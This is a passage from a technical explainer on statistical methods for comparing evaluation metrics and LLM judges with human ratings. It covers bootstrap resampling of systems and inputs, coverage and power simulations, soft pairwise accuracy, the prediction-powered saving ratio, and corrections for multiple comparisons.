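Some recent studies of language models as judges compute intervals for differences in correlation. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026), for example, takes a 95% interval from the differences across 10,000 resamples. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) instead computes one interval for the judge's correlation with human raters and another for the raters' correlation with each other. The two intervals overlapped on seven of eight quality dimensions, which the study treats as evidence that the judge is about as reliable as another human rater.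 Overlap is a poor criterion here, as it is with Williams' test. The study used the same resampling procedure for both intervals, so it could have drawn the same sessions for both correlations and subtracted one from the other to get an interval for the difference on each dimension.

### Too few systems to resample

Percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few units to draw from. The five per-input differences in the sign-flipping example were 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, −0.05 and 0.15. Across all 3,125 ways to draw five of them with replacement, the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0.03 to 0.24. This interval excludes zero, although the permutation test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.125. The usual t interval for an average runs from −0.02 to 0.30.

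The percentile interval for an average of 14 values is about 13% narrower than the t interval, and for six values it is about 30% narrower. In simulations of small AI evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that bootstrap intervals for rating-scale scores contained the true value 91% of the time with 15 data points and 95% with 100. For yes-or-no scores, the figures were only 63% and 89%. BCa, a popular correction to the percentile method, did worse, with 55% and 86%.

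Resampling systems creates ties. A draw of 14 systems contains only about nine different ones on average, and copies of a system have identical metric scores and identical human scores. On average, one pair in 14 consists of two copies of the same system. If Kendall's tau counts these pairs in the denominator but not the numerator, as the formula in the first section does, even a perfect metric averages only 0.93 over the resamples. Pairwise accuracy is instead inflated if the program counts a tie in both sets of scores as agreement, because each pair of copies then counts as a correct prediction. The same happens with soft pairwise accuracy. The simplest remedy is to leave out pairs of copies. Tau-b, the version of Kendall's coefficient that SciPy uses by default, does this automatically when the copies are the only ties. Repeated inputs don't cause this problem, because they only give some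 texts more weight in the averages.

Resampling very few systems causes problems besides ties. With six systems, about 2% of resamples contain only one or two different systems. The correlation is undefined with one system, and with two it is exactly 1 or −1 unless the scores tie. Each end of a 95% interval depends on the most extreme 2.5% of resamples, so these degenerate resamples can largely determine the endpoints. Six systems are therefore too few for a useful bootstrap interval at the system level.

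### Which source of variation each version counts

Statisticians have worked out how these methods behave for a simple average over a table, which is easier to analyze than a correlation. Suppose each score is the sum of an overall level, an effect of its system, an effect of its input, and noise that belongs to that output alone. Call the variances of these three random parts σ<sub>S</sub>², σ<sub>I</sub>² and σ<sub>C</sub>². If both systems and inputs are new each time, the average over the whole table has variance

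$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{NM}$$

McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, calculated that a bootstrap that draws rows and columns together counts the output-level noise three times. The noise makes the row averages differ, so drawing rows counts it once. It also makes the column averages differ, so drawing columns counts it again. The third count comes from the variation that remains in the table after removing the row and column averages. McCullagh also proved that no resampling scheme of this general kind gets the variance right, even in very large tables.

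The next table gives interval widths relative to the width of a correct interval for new systems and new inputs, with 16 systems and 100 inputs. It leaves out small corrections for the number of systems and inputs.

| What is redrawn | Estimated variance | Width, three equal variances | Width, output-level noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| single outputs | (σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>I</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²)/NM | 0.16 | 1.00 |
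| inputs | σ<sub>I</sub>²/M + σ<sub>C</sub>²/NM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| systems | σ<sub>S</sub>²/N + σ<sub>C</sub>²/NM | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| systems and inputs | σ<sub>S</sub>²/N + σ<sub>I</sub>²/M + 3σ<sub>C</sub>²/NM | 1.01 | 1.73 |

Resampling single outputs is the worst choice when systems or inputs have their own effects on the scores, because it treats 1,600 related scores as independent. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) shows that, for 100 million Netflix ratings, this would understate the variance due to differences between movies by a factor of about 56,000. Some studies of language model judges resample single responses, including *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which draws 5,000 bootstrap samples. This is fine if every response answers a different prompt and the claim concerns only the models that wrote them, but not if the same few prompts or models recur and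 the claim extends to new ones.

Owen recommends redrawing rows and columns, calls the result mildly conservative, and shows that the method still works when many cells are empty. The excess variance matters little if systems and inputs have sizable effects of their own. It can be corrected by subtracting twice the variance obtained by redrawing single outputs, but the corrected variance can be negative. Owen suggests that accepting a slightly wide interval may be better.

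The excess width may be larger for a difference between two similar metrics. Two versions of one metric tend to misjudge the same systems, and subtracting their correlations removes much of that shared error. Noise in individual outputs may then account for much of the remaining variance, and BOOT-BOTH counts that noise's variance three times. For an average, this can make the interval up to 1.73 times as wide as it should be. A correlation isn't an average, so this figure is only a guide.

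For an average, the correct interval width for new systems and new inputs lies between the BOOT-SYSTEMS and BOOT-BOTH widths, ignoring small-sample corrections. If both intervals for a difference between metrics exclude zero, the conclusion is the same whichever interval is used.

### The coverage simulation

Deutsch and colleagues tested the three versions on real summarization data. They randomly split both the systems and the inputs in half. From the first half of each, they computed a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human scores, then checked whether it contained the metric's correlation on the other halves. They repeated this 1,000 times for each data set.

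The metric was QAEval, which checks whether a summary contains the answers to questions generated from a reference summary. The data sets were TAC 2008, SummEval, and a set of 25 systems and 100 inputs that Bhandari and colleagues published in 2020. The last two both contain summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For comparison, the simulation included the standard interval from Fisher's transformation. These are the capture rates for system-level Pearson correlations:

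| Interval | TAC 2008 | SummEval | Bhandari |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOOT-INPUTS | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| BOOT-SYSTEMS | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| BOOT-BOTH | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues expected a good interval to contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time. By that standard BOOT-BOTH is the best of the three bootstrap methods on every data set, and they recommend it for typical use.

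### Why the target should be about 83%

A 95% confidence interval is meant to contain the *true* correlation in 95% of samples. The simulation checked whether it contained the correlation from another sample, which has an error of its own. If each sample's error is normal with standard deviation s, the gap between the two correlations has standard deviation √2 × s. The interval extends 1.96s to either side, so the chance that it contains the second correlation is

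$$P\left(|Z|<\frac{1.96}{\sqrt2}\right)=P(|Z|<1.39)\approx 0.834$$

where Z here is a standard normal variable, not the table of human scores. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, gives the same figure for averages and calls the belief that it should be 95% the "confidence level misconception". Most of the leading researchers who answered an online survey in psychology, neuroscience and medicine seemed to hold it.

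The figure holds for correlations too. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, simulated 50,000 pairs of studies for each of many combinations of sample size and true correlation. When both studies had the same size, from 100 to 1,000 observations, the first study's 95% interval contained the second's correlation 83% to 84% of the time. When the sizes differed, the rate ranged from 44% to 94%. Cheng, Li and Liu (2018), in *Limited Usefulness of Capture Procedure and Capture Percentage for Evaluating Reproducibility*, object to such capture rates partly because they depend on the two sample sizes. This dependence matters little for Deutsch and colleagues' simulation, because its halves were equal or nearly equal in size.

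An interval that really did contain the second correlation 95% of the time would be 1.41 times too wide and would contain the true correlation 99.4% of the time. Judging methods by how close they come to 95% therefore favors intervals that are too wide. Under the same normal approximation, each capture rate implies a width relative to a correct interval:

| Interval | TAC 2008 | SummEval | Bhandari |
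|---|---|---|---|
| BOOT-INPUTS | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| BOOT-SYSTEMS | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| BOOT-BOTH | 0.97 | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| Fisher | 0.78 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

BOOT-BOTH is still the best method on TAC 2008, but its intervals were much too wide on the other two data sets, which is the direction the theory predicts. On those two, BOOT-SYSTEMS and Fisher's formula both gave intervals closer to the right width. BOOT-INPUTS gave intervals that were too narrow on all three data sets, so the warning against using it for claims about new systems still applies.

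These widths are rough. Half of SummEval is only eight systems, and correlations from eight points are far from normally distributed. Even for averages of normal data, the target rises to about 86% with eight observations, though that is still well below 98%. The 1,000 splits of SummEval reuse the same 16 systems, so the results are less precise than 1,000 independent repetitions would be, and they can't show whether BOOT-SYSTEMS is better than Fisher's formula.

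At the input level, BOOT-BOTH had capture rates of 88% to 93%, compared with 72% to 73% for BOOT-SYSTEMS and 62% to 73% for BOOT-INPUTS. The target was 83%, so BOOT-BOTH's intervals were again somewhat too wide and the other two methods' intervals were too narrow. Intervals from Fisher's formula captured the other half's correlation every time, because the formula doesn't account for the noise that averaging over inputs removes.

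The simulation tested intervals for one correlation only. Its capture rates don't show how accurate the intervals for a difference between two metrics are.

Predicting what the next study will find requires a prediction interval, which allows for the error in both studies. For a correlation of 0.90 on 14 systems, the confidence interval is 0.71 to 0.97. If the second study also has 14 systems, adding its error on Fisher's scale and converting back gives a prediction interval of 0.56 to 0.98. Spence and Stanley mention this method but prefer their own, which they tested only for true correlations up to 0.50 and at least 100 observations. In this example, their formula gives an upper limit of 1.10, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

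### How wide the intervals are in practice

Deutsch and colleagues used BOOT-BOTH to compute intervals for the Kendall correlations of common summarization metrics. For ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts shared two-word phrases, the system-level interval was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008 and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. Without ties, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, so these intervals translate as follows:

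| Data set | Systems | Interval for tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 58 | 0.49 to 0.74 | 13% to 26% |
| SummEval | 16 | −0.09 to 0.84 | 8% to 55% |

The SummEval data are therefore compatible with ROUGE-2 predicting very well which summarizer people prefer, and also with it doing slightly worse than a coin flip. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that either extreme is true, and cite an earlier estimate that ROUGE misranks about 37% of pairs among the best systems in the TAC evaluations from 2008 to 2011.

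The SummEval interval is probably too wide, given the simulation. Dividing its width by 1.68, the factor by which QAEval's interval was too wide on the same data, gives roughly 0.10 to 0.65. This adjustment is crude because the 1.68 comes from a different metric's Pearson correlation on half the data, while the interval here is for ROUGE-2's Kendall correlation on all of it. Even with the narrower interval, ROUGE-2 could be misranking anywhere from 18% to 45% of pairs.

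The intervals were generally narrower on the Bhandari data than on SummEval, and the correlations were higher. Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to how each team chose its summaries. Bhandari and colleagues deliberately mixed low-scoring and high-scoring summaries, which are easier to tell apart, while the SummEval team picked summaries at random. A narrow interval from one dataset may therefore not hold for another whose summaries are closer in quality.

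One way to narrow the intervals without collecting more human ratings is to run the metric on more texts than humans have rated. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) scores the entire test set with each metric, which makes the metric's system averages more stable and the intervals narrower. Those intervals come from BOOT-INPUTS, though, so the improvement applies to uncertainty about the inputs, not to the uncertainty that comes from having only 16 systems in SummEval.

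## How often the tests find a real difference, and how the agreement measure changes that

With only 16 systems, the bootstrap intervals for a metric's correlation were so wide that a test on the same data could easily miss a real difference between two metrics. How often that happens depends on both the test and the agreement measure.

### The power simulation

Measuring a test's power requires a pair of metrics in which one is known to be better, and no published pair is certain to meet that requirement. Deutsch and colleagues therefore made their own pairs from ROUGE-1, which counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. They made copies of ROUGE-1 that use only a random k% of the summary's words, and assumed that the original was better than any copy.

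The power analysis used SummEval, which has 16 systems and 100 inputs. For each value of k, it tested ROUGE-1 against a copy 1,000 times and took the share of significant results as the power. The tests were PERM-BOTH, the paired bootstrap test based on BOOT-BOTH, and Williams' test, all with Pearson correlations.

PERM-BOTH found the difference most often for every k, at both the system and input levels. At the system level, the paired bootstrap and Williams' test had power near zero, however few words the copy used. As k approached 100%, the copy became almost identical to the original, and the power of all three tests fell toward zero.

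Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend PERM-BOTH and advise against Williams' test for summarization, though they expect Williams' test to have more power in translation. They also warn that comparing tests that make different assumptions about systems and inputs is "not necessarily fair".

### Why Williams' test found nothing

Deutsch and colleagues attribute this to low correlations. ROUGE-1's system-level correlation with human scores was about 0.6, while metrics in the 2019 WMT evaluation of German–English translation averaged 0.9. Williams' test found significant differences for 81 of the 231 pairs of metrics in that evaluation. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only 3 remained significant.

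The formula behaves the same way. With 16 systems and two metrics that correlate with each other at 0.95, human correlations of 0.90 and 0.80 give t = 2.86 and a one-sided p-value of 0.007. Correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 give t = 1.48 and p = 0.08.

Williams' test, like any test that accounts for the choice of systems, should lose power at lower correlations. The standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − r²)/√N, which is more than three times as large at r = 0.6 as at r = 0.9, so the same gap of 0.10 is weaker evidence when the correlations are lower.

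A noisy copy is also hard to detect with so few systems. If Y is X plus noise unrelated to the human scores, Y's correlation with humans is on average r<sub>XY</sub> times r<sub>XZ</sub>. Putting that into Williams' formula and dropping its small second term gives

$$t\approx\frac{r_{XZ}}{\sqrt{1-r_{XZ}^2}}\sqrt{\frac{(n-3)(1-r_{XY})}{2}}$$

With 16 systems, t must exceed 1.77 to be significant. The full formula gives these values:

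| Copy's correlation with the original | t if the original correlates with humans at 0.60 | t if it correlates at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.32 |
| 0.50 | 1.34 | 3.44 |

In the last row, the noise halves the copy's correlation with human scores, but a typical result still isn't significant if the original's correlation was 0.60.

### What the simulation can show

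Besides being noisier than ROUGE-1, the damaged copy can behave more like recall, the share of the reference that appears in the summary. For SummEval, Deutsch and colleagues used the F1 version of ROUGE-1, which balances recall against the share of the summary that appears in the reference. If m words match, F1 is 2m divided by the combined length of the summary and the reference. Removing words shortens the summary but not the reference, so when k is small the score is almost proportional to recall.

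Against a 60-word reference, a 40-word summary with 20 matching words and an 80-word summary with 28 both have an F1 of 0.40. A copy of the metric that counts only 20% of each summary's words gives them about 0.12 and 0.15, so it scores the longer summary higher. The copy may agree less well with human ratings than the original metric does, but the simulation relies on this assumption without checking it.

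The trials also weren't independent samples. Each one redrew the words but kept the same systems, inputs and human scores, and averaging over 100 summaries removes most of the variation that redrawing causes, so the 1,000 trials were nearly repeats of one trial. This probably explains how power could be near zero, which is below the 5% that a test would have if it ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time.

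The choice of a damaged copy affects the three tests differently. Dropping words adds noise that is unrelated from one output to the next. PERM-BOTH is valid for such noise, but it is the worst case for BOOT-BOTH, which counts the noise three times. For a simple average, a one-sided BOOT-BOTH test at the 5% level would reject only about 0.2% of the time when the metrics are equally good.

Real metrics also consistently score particular systems too high or too low. In the earlier example with 14 systems and 100 inputs, this gave PERM-BOTH a false positive rate of about 24% for claims about new systems, so its high power in the simulation isn't enough reason to recommend it.

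A fairer simulation would include pairs of equally good metrics with separate biases for each system. One could then adjust each test's threshold until it rejected the null hypothesis for 5% of those pairs, and compare power at the adjusted thresholds. The simulation should also include PERM-INPUTS and PERM-SYSTEMS, which Deutsch and colleagues left out.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Researchers can also find more differences by keeping the same test and changing the agreement measure. Thompson and colleagues introduced soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024 partly for this reason. WMT adopted it as its official system-level measure that year, and *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses it following the 2026 metrics task at IWSLT, a conference on spoken language translation.

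Thompson and colleagues object to ordinary pairwise accuracy because people comparing two systems also want to know whether the difference is significant. A metric should therefore match both the direction of the human preference and how certain it is.

SPA measures certainty with p-values. For systems i and k, a one-sided permutation test gives p<sub>ik</sub>, the share of random swaps that produce a difference at least as large as i's lead over k. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, 0.5 that the scores can't separate them, and a value near 1 that k is clearly better. With p<sup>h</sup> from the human scores and p<sup>m</sup> from the metric's scores,

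$$\mathrm{SPA}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\left(1-\left|p^{h}_{ik}-p^{m}_{ik}\right|\right)$$

Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 turns this back into pairwise accuracy.

Systems C and D in the invented tables show the difference. The human scores for C minus those for D are 5, −1 and −1, which add up to 3, so C has the higher average only because of one input. Four of the eight ways to assign signs to these numbers give a sum of at least 3, so the human p-value is 0.50.

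X's differences are 2, 2 and −1, which also add up to 3. Two of the eight patterns give a sum of at least 3, so X's p-value is 0.25. Y's differences are 3, −2 and −4, which add up to −3. Six patterns give a sum of at least −3, so Y's p-value is 0.75. X favors C and Y favors D, but both p-values are 0.25 away from the human value, so each metric scores 0.75 for this pair. Pairwise accuracy gives X the full point and Y none.

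| Pair | Human p | X's p | Y's p | Credit for X | Credit for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A and C | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average | | | | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Y scores slightly higher than X on SPA, although X has the higher pairwise accuracy (1.00 versus 0.83). X loses credit on B and C because its scores favor B more strongly than the human judgments do. Three inputs are too few for meaningful p-values, but the same reversal can happen with a thousand.

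The size of the test set also affects SPA. Suppose system i beats system k by 0.1 standard deviations per input in the human scores, and k beats i by the same amount in the metric's scores. With 100 inputs, the human p-value is about 0.16 and the metric's is 0.84, so the metric still scores 0.32 on this pair despite ordering it wrongly. With 1,000 inputs, the p-values are close to 0 and 1, and the metric scores almost nothing. As the test set grows, SPA approaches pairwise accuracy for any systems that truly differ. SPA values from test sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and a significant difference in SPA applies to test sets of about the size used.

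Gao and colleagues (2026) call SPA a heuristic because a p-value is neither the size of a difference nor a calibrated probability.

To test a difference in SPA, a program has to recompute the metrics' p-values for every pair of systems after each swap. The shared batch of random swaps described earlier makes this feasible.

PERM-INPUTS works better than PERM-BOTH for SPA, for the same reason it works better for input-level correlations. After a PERM-BOTH shuffle, about half of the comparisons between two systems mix scores from both metrics, which adds noise to the p-values that SPA uses.

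### How many more differences SPA finds

Thompson and colleagues ran PERM-INPUTS on six WMT data sets and counted the pairs of metrics that differed significantly under each measure.

| Data set | Pairs of metrics | Significant, pairwise accuracy | Significant, SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 210 | 108 | 163 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 210 | 150 | 177 |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 190 | 88 | 133 |
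| WMT23 English–German | 276 | 171 | 206 |
| WMT23 Hebrew–English | 300 | 180 | 224 |
| WMT23 Chinese–English | 300 | 186 | 229 |

The increase averages 31%. It is about 50% for two of the data sets and about 20% for the other four.

Thompson and colleagues think rounding acts like random noise. When humans barely prefer one system, a few different inputs can reverse the preference, which switches the pair's contribution to pairwise accuracy between 0 and 1 but changes its contribution to SPA only a little. If rounding only added noise, SPA would rank the metrics much as pairwise accuracy does but separate more of them, which is roughly what they found. SPA also gave more stable results when they removed systems at random. For two strong metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-23, its confidence intervals were narrower than those for pairwise accuracy.

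Part of the gain comes simply from breaking ties between metrics. On the 2022 English–German data, the worst metric ordered 57 of the 91 pairs of systems correctly and the best ordered 74. The 21 metrics therefore had only 18 possible values, so some had to tie. Five shared one value, and no test could separate the ten pairs of metrics they form.

The 2025 WMT results show the same pattern on more data. Lavie and colleagues scored 45 metrics with both SPA and pairwise accuracy on 14 language pairs, using PERM-BOTH with 1,000 resamples. The two scores differed by less than 0.01 for 39 of the 45 metrics. Yet SPA divided the metrics into 20 significance clusters, groups that share a rank because the tests did not separate them, while pairwise accuracy produced only 10. GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref, a metric built on OpenAI's o3, shared first place under SPA, and Claude 4 joined them under pairwise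 accuracy.

This is good evidence for SPA over pairwise accuracy, because SPA gave more significant differences while ranking the metrics in almost the same order. The number of clusters is less reliable, since PERM-BOTH can give a significant result when the difference is due only to which systems happened to be tested.

### The saving ratio

Gao and colleagues introduced another measure in 2026, the prediction-powered saving ratio, which separates more metrics than SPA does. It is based on a different use of metrics. Suppose humans have rated two systems on some inputs, and a metric has scored the same systems on many more. One can estimate the difference between the systems from the metric's scores on the unrated inputs and use the rated inputs to correct the metric's bias. The estimate is unbiased even if the metric is poor, but a good metric makes it more precise, so it requires fewer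 human ratings.

If there are many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of ratings saved is about the squared correlation between the human and metric differences for those two systems. The saving ratio averages this over all pairs of systems:

$$\text{saving ratio}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\operatorname{Corr}\left\{(z_{ij}-z_{kj},\ x_{ij}-x_{kj})\right\}_{j=1}^{M}{}^{2}$$

A ratio of 0.40 means that 60 rated inputs give about the same precision as 100 would without the metric.

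For systems C and D, the human differences of 5, −1 and −1 correlate at 0.50 with X's differences and at 0.96 with Y's. X would therefore save 25% of the ratings and Y 92%. Y puts the two systems in the wrong order because it scores C too low, but the error is similar on every input, so the rated inputs correct for it.

Savings on real data are much smaller. The best metric on the WMT22 English–German data, a version of Google's MetricX, had a ratio of 0.155, while BLEU had 0.013.

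Gao and colleagues tested every pair of metrics on six data sets with PERM-INPUTS. The table gives the number of significant differences:

| Data set | Pairs of metrics | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | SPA | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | 465 | 355 | 284 | 196 | 306 | 412 |
| WMT22 English–Russian | 435 | 354 | 289 | 270 | 314 | 373 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | 465 | 402 | 348 | 315 | 358 | 422 |
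| WMT23 English–Chinese | 561 | 493 | 423 | 409 | 440 | 507 |
| WMT23 Japanese–English | 595 | 389 | 266 | 272 | 338 | 500 |
| WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian | 300 | 234 | 208 | 197 | 225 | 247 |

Over all six data sets, the test found a significant difference between the two metrics in 87% of pairs with the saving ratio, 79% with Pearson, 70% with SPA, 64% with Spearman and 59% with Kendall. On the English–German data, changing the agreement measure while keeping the same systems, inputs, human scores and test more than doubled the number of significant differences. Ties explain little of that increase, since Kendall's tau gave both metrics exactly the same value in only 30 of the 465 pairs.

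The saving ratio benefits from the large number of inputs. On the English–German data, each of its correlations uses 1,315 points, while a system-level correlation uses 14. Measures designed for single outputs have the same advantage. Input-level Pearson correlation separated 421 of the 465 pairs, slightly more than the saving ratio. The measure from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), which computes one correlation from the score differences for all pairs of systems and all inputs, separated 403.

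An earlier study with more kinds of text found a similar ordering. In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared twelve correlation measures on 30 data sets covering summaries, stories, dialogue, translations and descriptions of data. They rated each measure by its average p-value over all pairs of metrics, an approach borrowed from research on search engines, and used two-sided PERM-BOTH tests. Pearson's r did best, then Spearman, then Kendall. Of the four groupings, flattening the whole table into one list did best and averaging by system did worst.

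### Whether more significant results make a better measure

An agreement measure that yields few significant differences between metrics isn't much help in choosing one, but yielding many doesn't by itself make a measure good. If we replaced the human scores with the length of each translation, annotator disagreement would no longer add noise, and many differences between metrics would probably be significant. Those differences would only show which metrics follow length more closely.

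Pearson's r is a more realistic example of the problem with ranking agreement measures by how many metrics they separate. It separated more metrics than SPA did on all six data sets, so by that standard WMT should return to it. WMT gave up Pearson's r in 2021, partly because a few outlying systems could dominate it.

The saving ratio ranks metrics quite differently from the measures of agreement. These are the ranks of four metrics among the 31 on the WMT22 English–German data:

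| Metric | Pearson | Kendall | SPA | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (XL, trained on expert error ratings) | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| COMET-20 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| YiSi-1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| COMET-QE | 28 | 21 | 18 | 14 |

COMET-20 is the best choice by SPA for ranking systems with a metric alone, but any of nine other metrics would be better for combining with human ratings. A significant difference in the saving ratio doesn't show which metric ranks systems better on its own, and Gao and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that the ratio can't replace the other measures. Because the ratio squares each correlation, even a metric that consistently scores the worse output higher can get a good ratio.

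The ratio works for its intended purpose. Gao and colleagues simulated how many human ratings each metric saved while keeping 80% power to detect differences between systems. Across metrics, the savings correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the data set. This supports a measure better than a count of significant differences does, because it compares the measure with the result people want, which is needing fewer human ratings.

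The counts also depend on the kind of test. PERM-INPUTS holds the systems fixed, so it favors measures that change little when the inputs change, even if another set of systems would reverse the ranking. The 2024 study's stability check has the same limitation, since it split the inputs in half and kept all the systems. Counts from PERM-SYSTEMS could put the measures in a different order and would be more relevant to claims about future systems.

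The choice of systems can even change which quality a measure rewards. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, study human scores that add up two kinds of translation errors: errors of adequacy, where the meaning is wrong, and errors of fluency, where the language is unnatural. If the systems differ mainly in adequacy, adequacy largely determines the human ranking, and metrics that are sensitive to meaning come out ahead. They describe the balance as

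$$\beta=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

where σ<sub>a</sub> and σ<sub>f</sub> are the standard deviations of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. If adequacy varies three times as much as fluency, β is 0.9. A metric that ignores fluency could then do very well on SPA, and more inputs would only make its lead more significant.

As a remedy, Shayegh and Kazemi give the systems unequal weights w<sub>i</sub>, chosen to reach a target β while staying as close to equal as possible. Each pair's credit in SPA counts in proportion to w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>k</sub>. The p-values don't change, so the method is easy to add to an existing evaluation. It can't determine the right balance, though, because nobody knows how future systems will differ. The right balance may also depend on the user, since a legal translator may care mostly about adequacy and a publisher of novels more about fluency.

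Researchers should therefore choose the measure that suits the intended use before they run any tests. Trying all five measures in the table and reporting whichever gives p < 0.05 would produce a false positive up to 23% of the time if the five tests were independent. They aren't, so the true rate is probably lower, but still above 5%.

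## Comparing many metrics at once: corrections, clusters and the WMT procedure

The tests so far compare two metrics, but an evaluation usually ranks dozens. The main results table of the 2025 WMT evaluation has 45 metrics, which make 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 pairs. If all 45 were equally good and each test had a 5% false positive rate, about 50 of the 990 differences would be significant by chance. WMT's toolkit would produce nearer 99, because it runs each one-sided test in favor of the higher-scoring metric, which doubles the false positive rate.

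The assumption that all the metrics are equally good is extreme. If 900 of the pairs truly differ, only the other 90 can produce false positives, and about nine of them will. But nobody can tell which nine, and a reader who focuses on the most surprising result in the table has a good chance of picking one of them.

### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For m independent tests in which every null hypothesis is true, it is 1 − 0.95<sup>m</sup>, or 40% for ten tests and practically 100% for 990.

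The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold, here 0.05, by the number of tests, m. Each true null hypothesis then has at most a 0.05/m chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%. For 990 pairs, the threshold becomes about 0.00005.

Sture Holm published a better version in 1979. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, rejecting hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The guarantee is the same as Bonferroni's. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones, so the threshold for that hypothesis is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that small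 is at most 5%. Holm's method rejects everything that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni's.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a weaker guarantee in 1995. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=E\left[\frac{\text{false positives}}{\max(\text{significant results},\,1)}\right]$$

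The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05 × i/m, and rejects the null hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

Five metrics make ten pairs. Here are ten invented p-values with the threshold that each method applies:

| Order | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
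| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0210 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0280 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2000 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.4500 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.7000 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, seven differences are significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg six.

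On a large table where most metrics really differ, the last method is hardly stricter than no correction. With 700 significant differences among 990 pairs, its threshold is 0.05 × 700/990 = 0.035. The method suits readers who want an overall picture of the field and can accept that up to 5% of the 700 may be wrong, but it is less suitable for those who will act on a single comparison.

The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. A paper that compares one new metric with 12 baselines runs 12 tests, not 990, so the strictest Holm threshold is 0.0042. If the paper claims that the new metric beats *every* baseline, it needs no correction. That claim requires a significant result against all 12 baselines. If it is false, at least one baseline is at least as good as the new metric, and the test against that baseline comes out significant at most 5% of the time. The paper does need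 a correction if it will report whichever of the 12 comparisons are significant.

In 2021, Deutsch and colleagues ran PERM-BOTH on every pair of summarization metrics and marked the differences that remained significant after Bonferroni's correction. Many of the newer metrics showed no significant improvement over ROUGE, but QAEval and BERTScore did in some settings. BERTScore compares word representations much as YiSi-1 does. These comparisons predate language model judges, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

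### How dependence between the pairs matters

The 990 comparisons come from only 45 metrics, all scored against the same human judgments. If chance raises one metric's score in the sample, it increases that metric's lead over many equally good metrics at once. This doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes the number vary more from table to table, so one table may have hardly any and another well over a hundred.

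Tests that share a metric tend to produce false positives together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. Five equally good metrics form ten pairs. If their agreement scores have independent normal errors of the same size, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly in a two-sided test at the 5% level is about 29%, compared with 40% for ten independent tests. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections keep this chance at or below the chosen level however the tests depend on one another, but they are stricter than necessary when the tests overlap like this.

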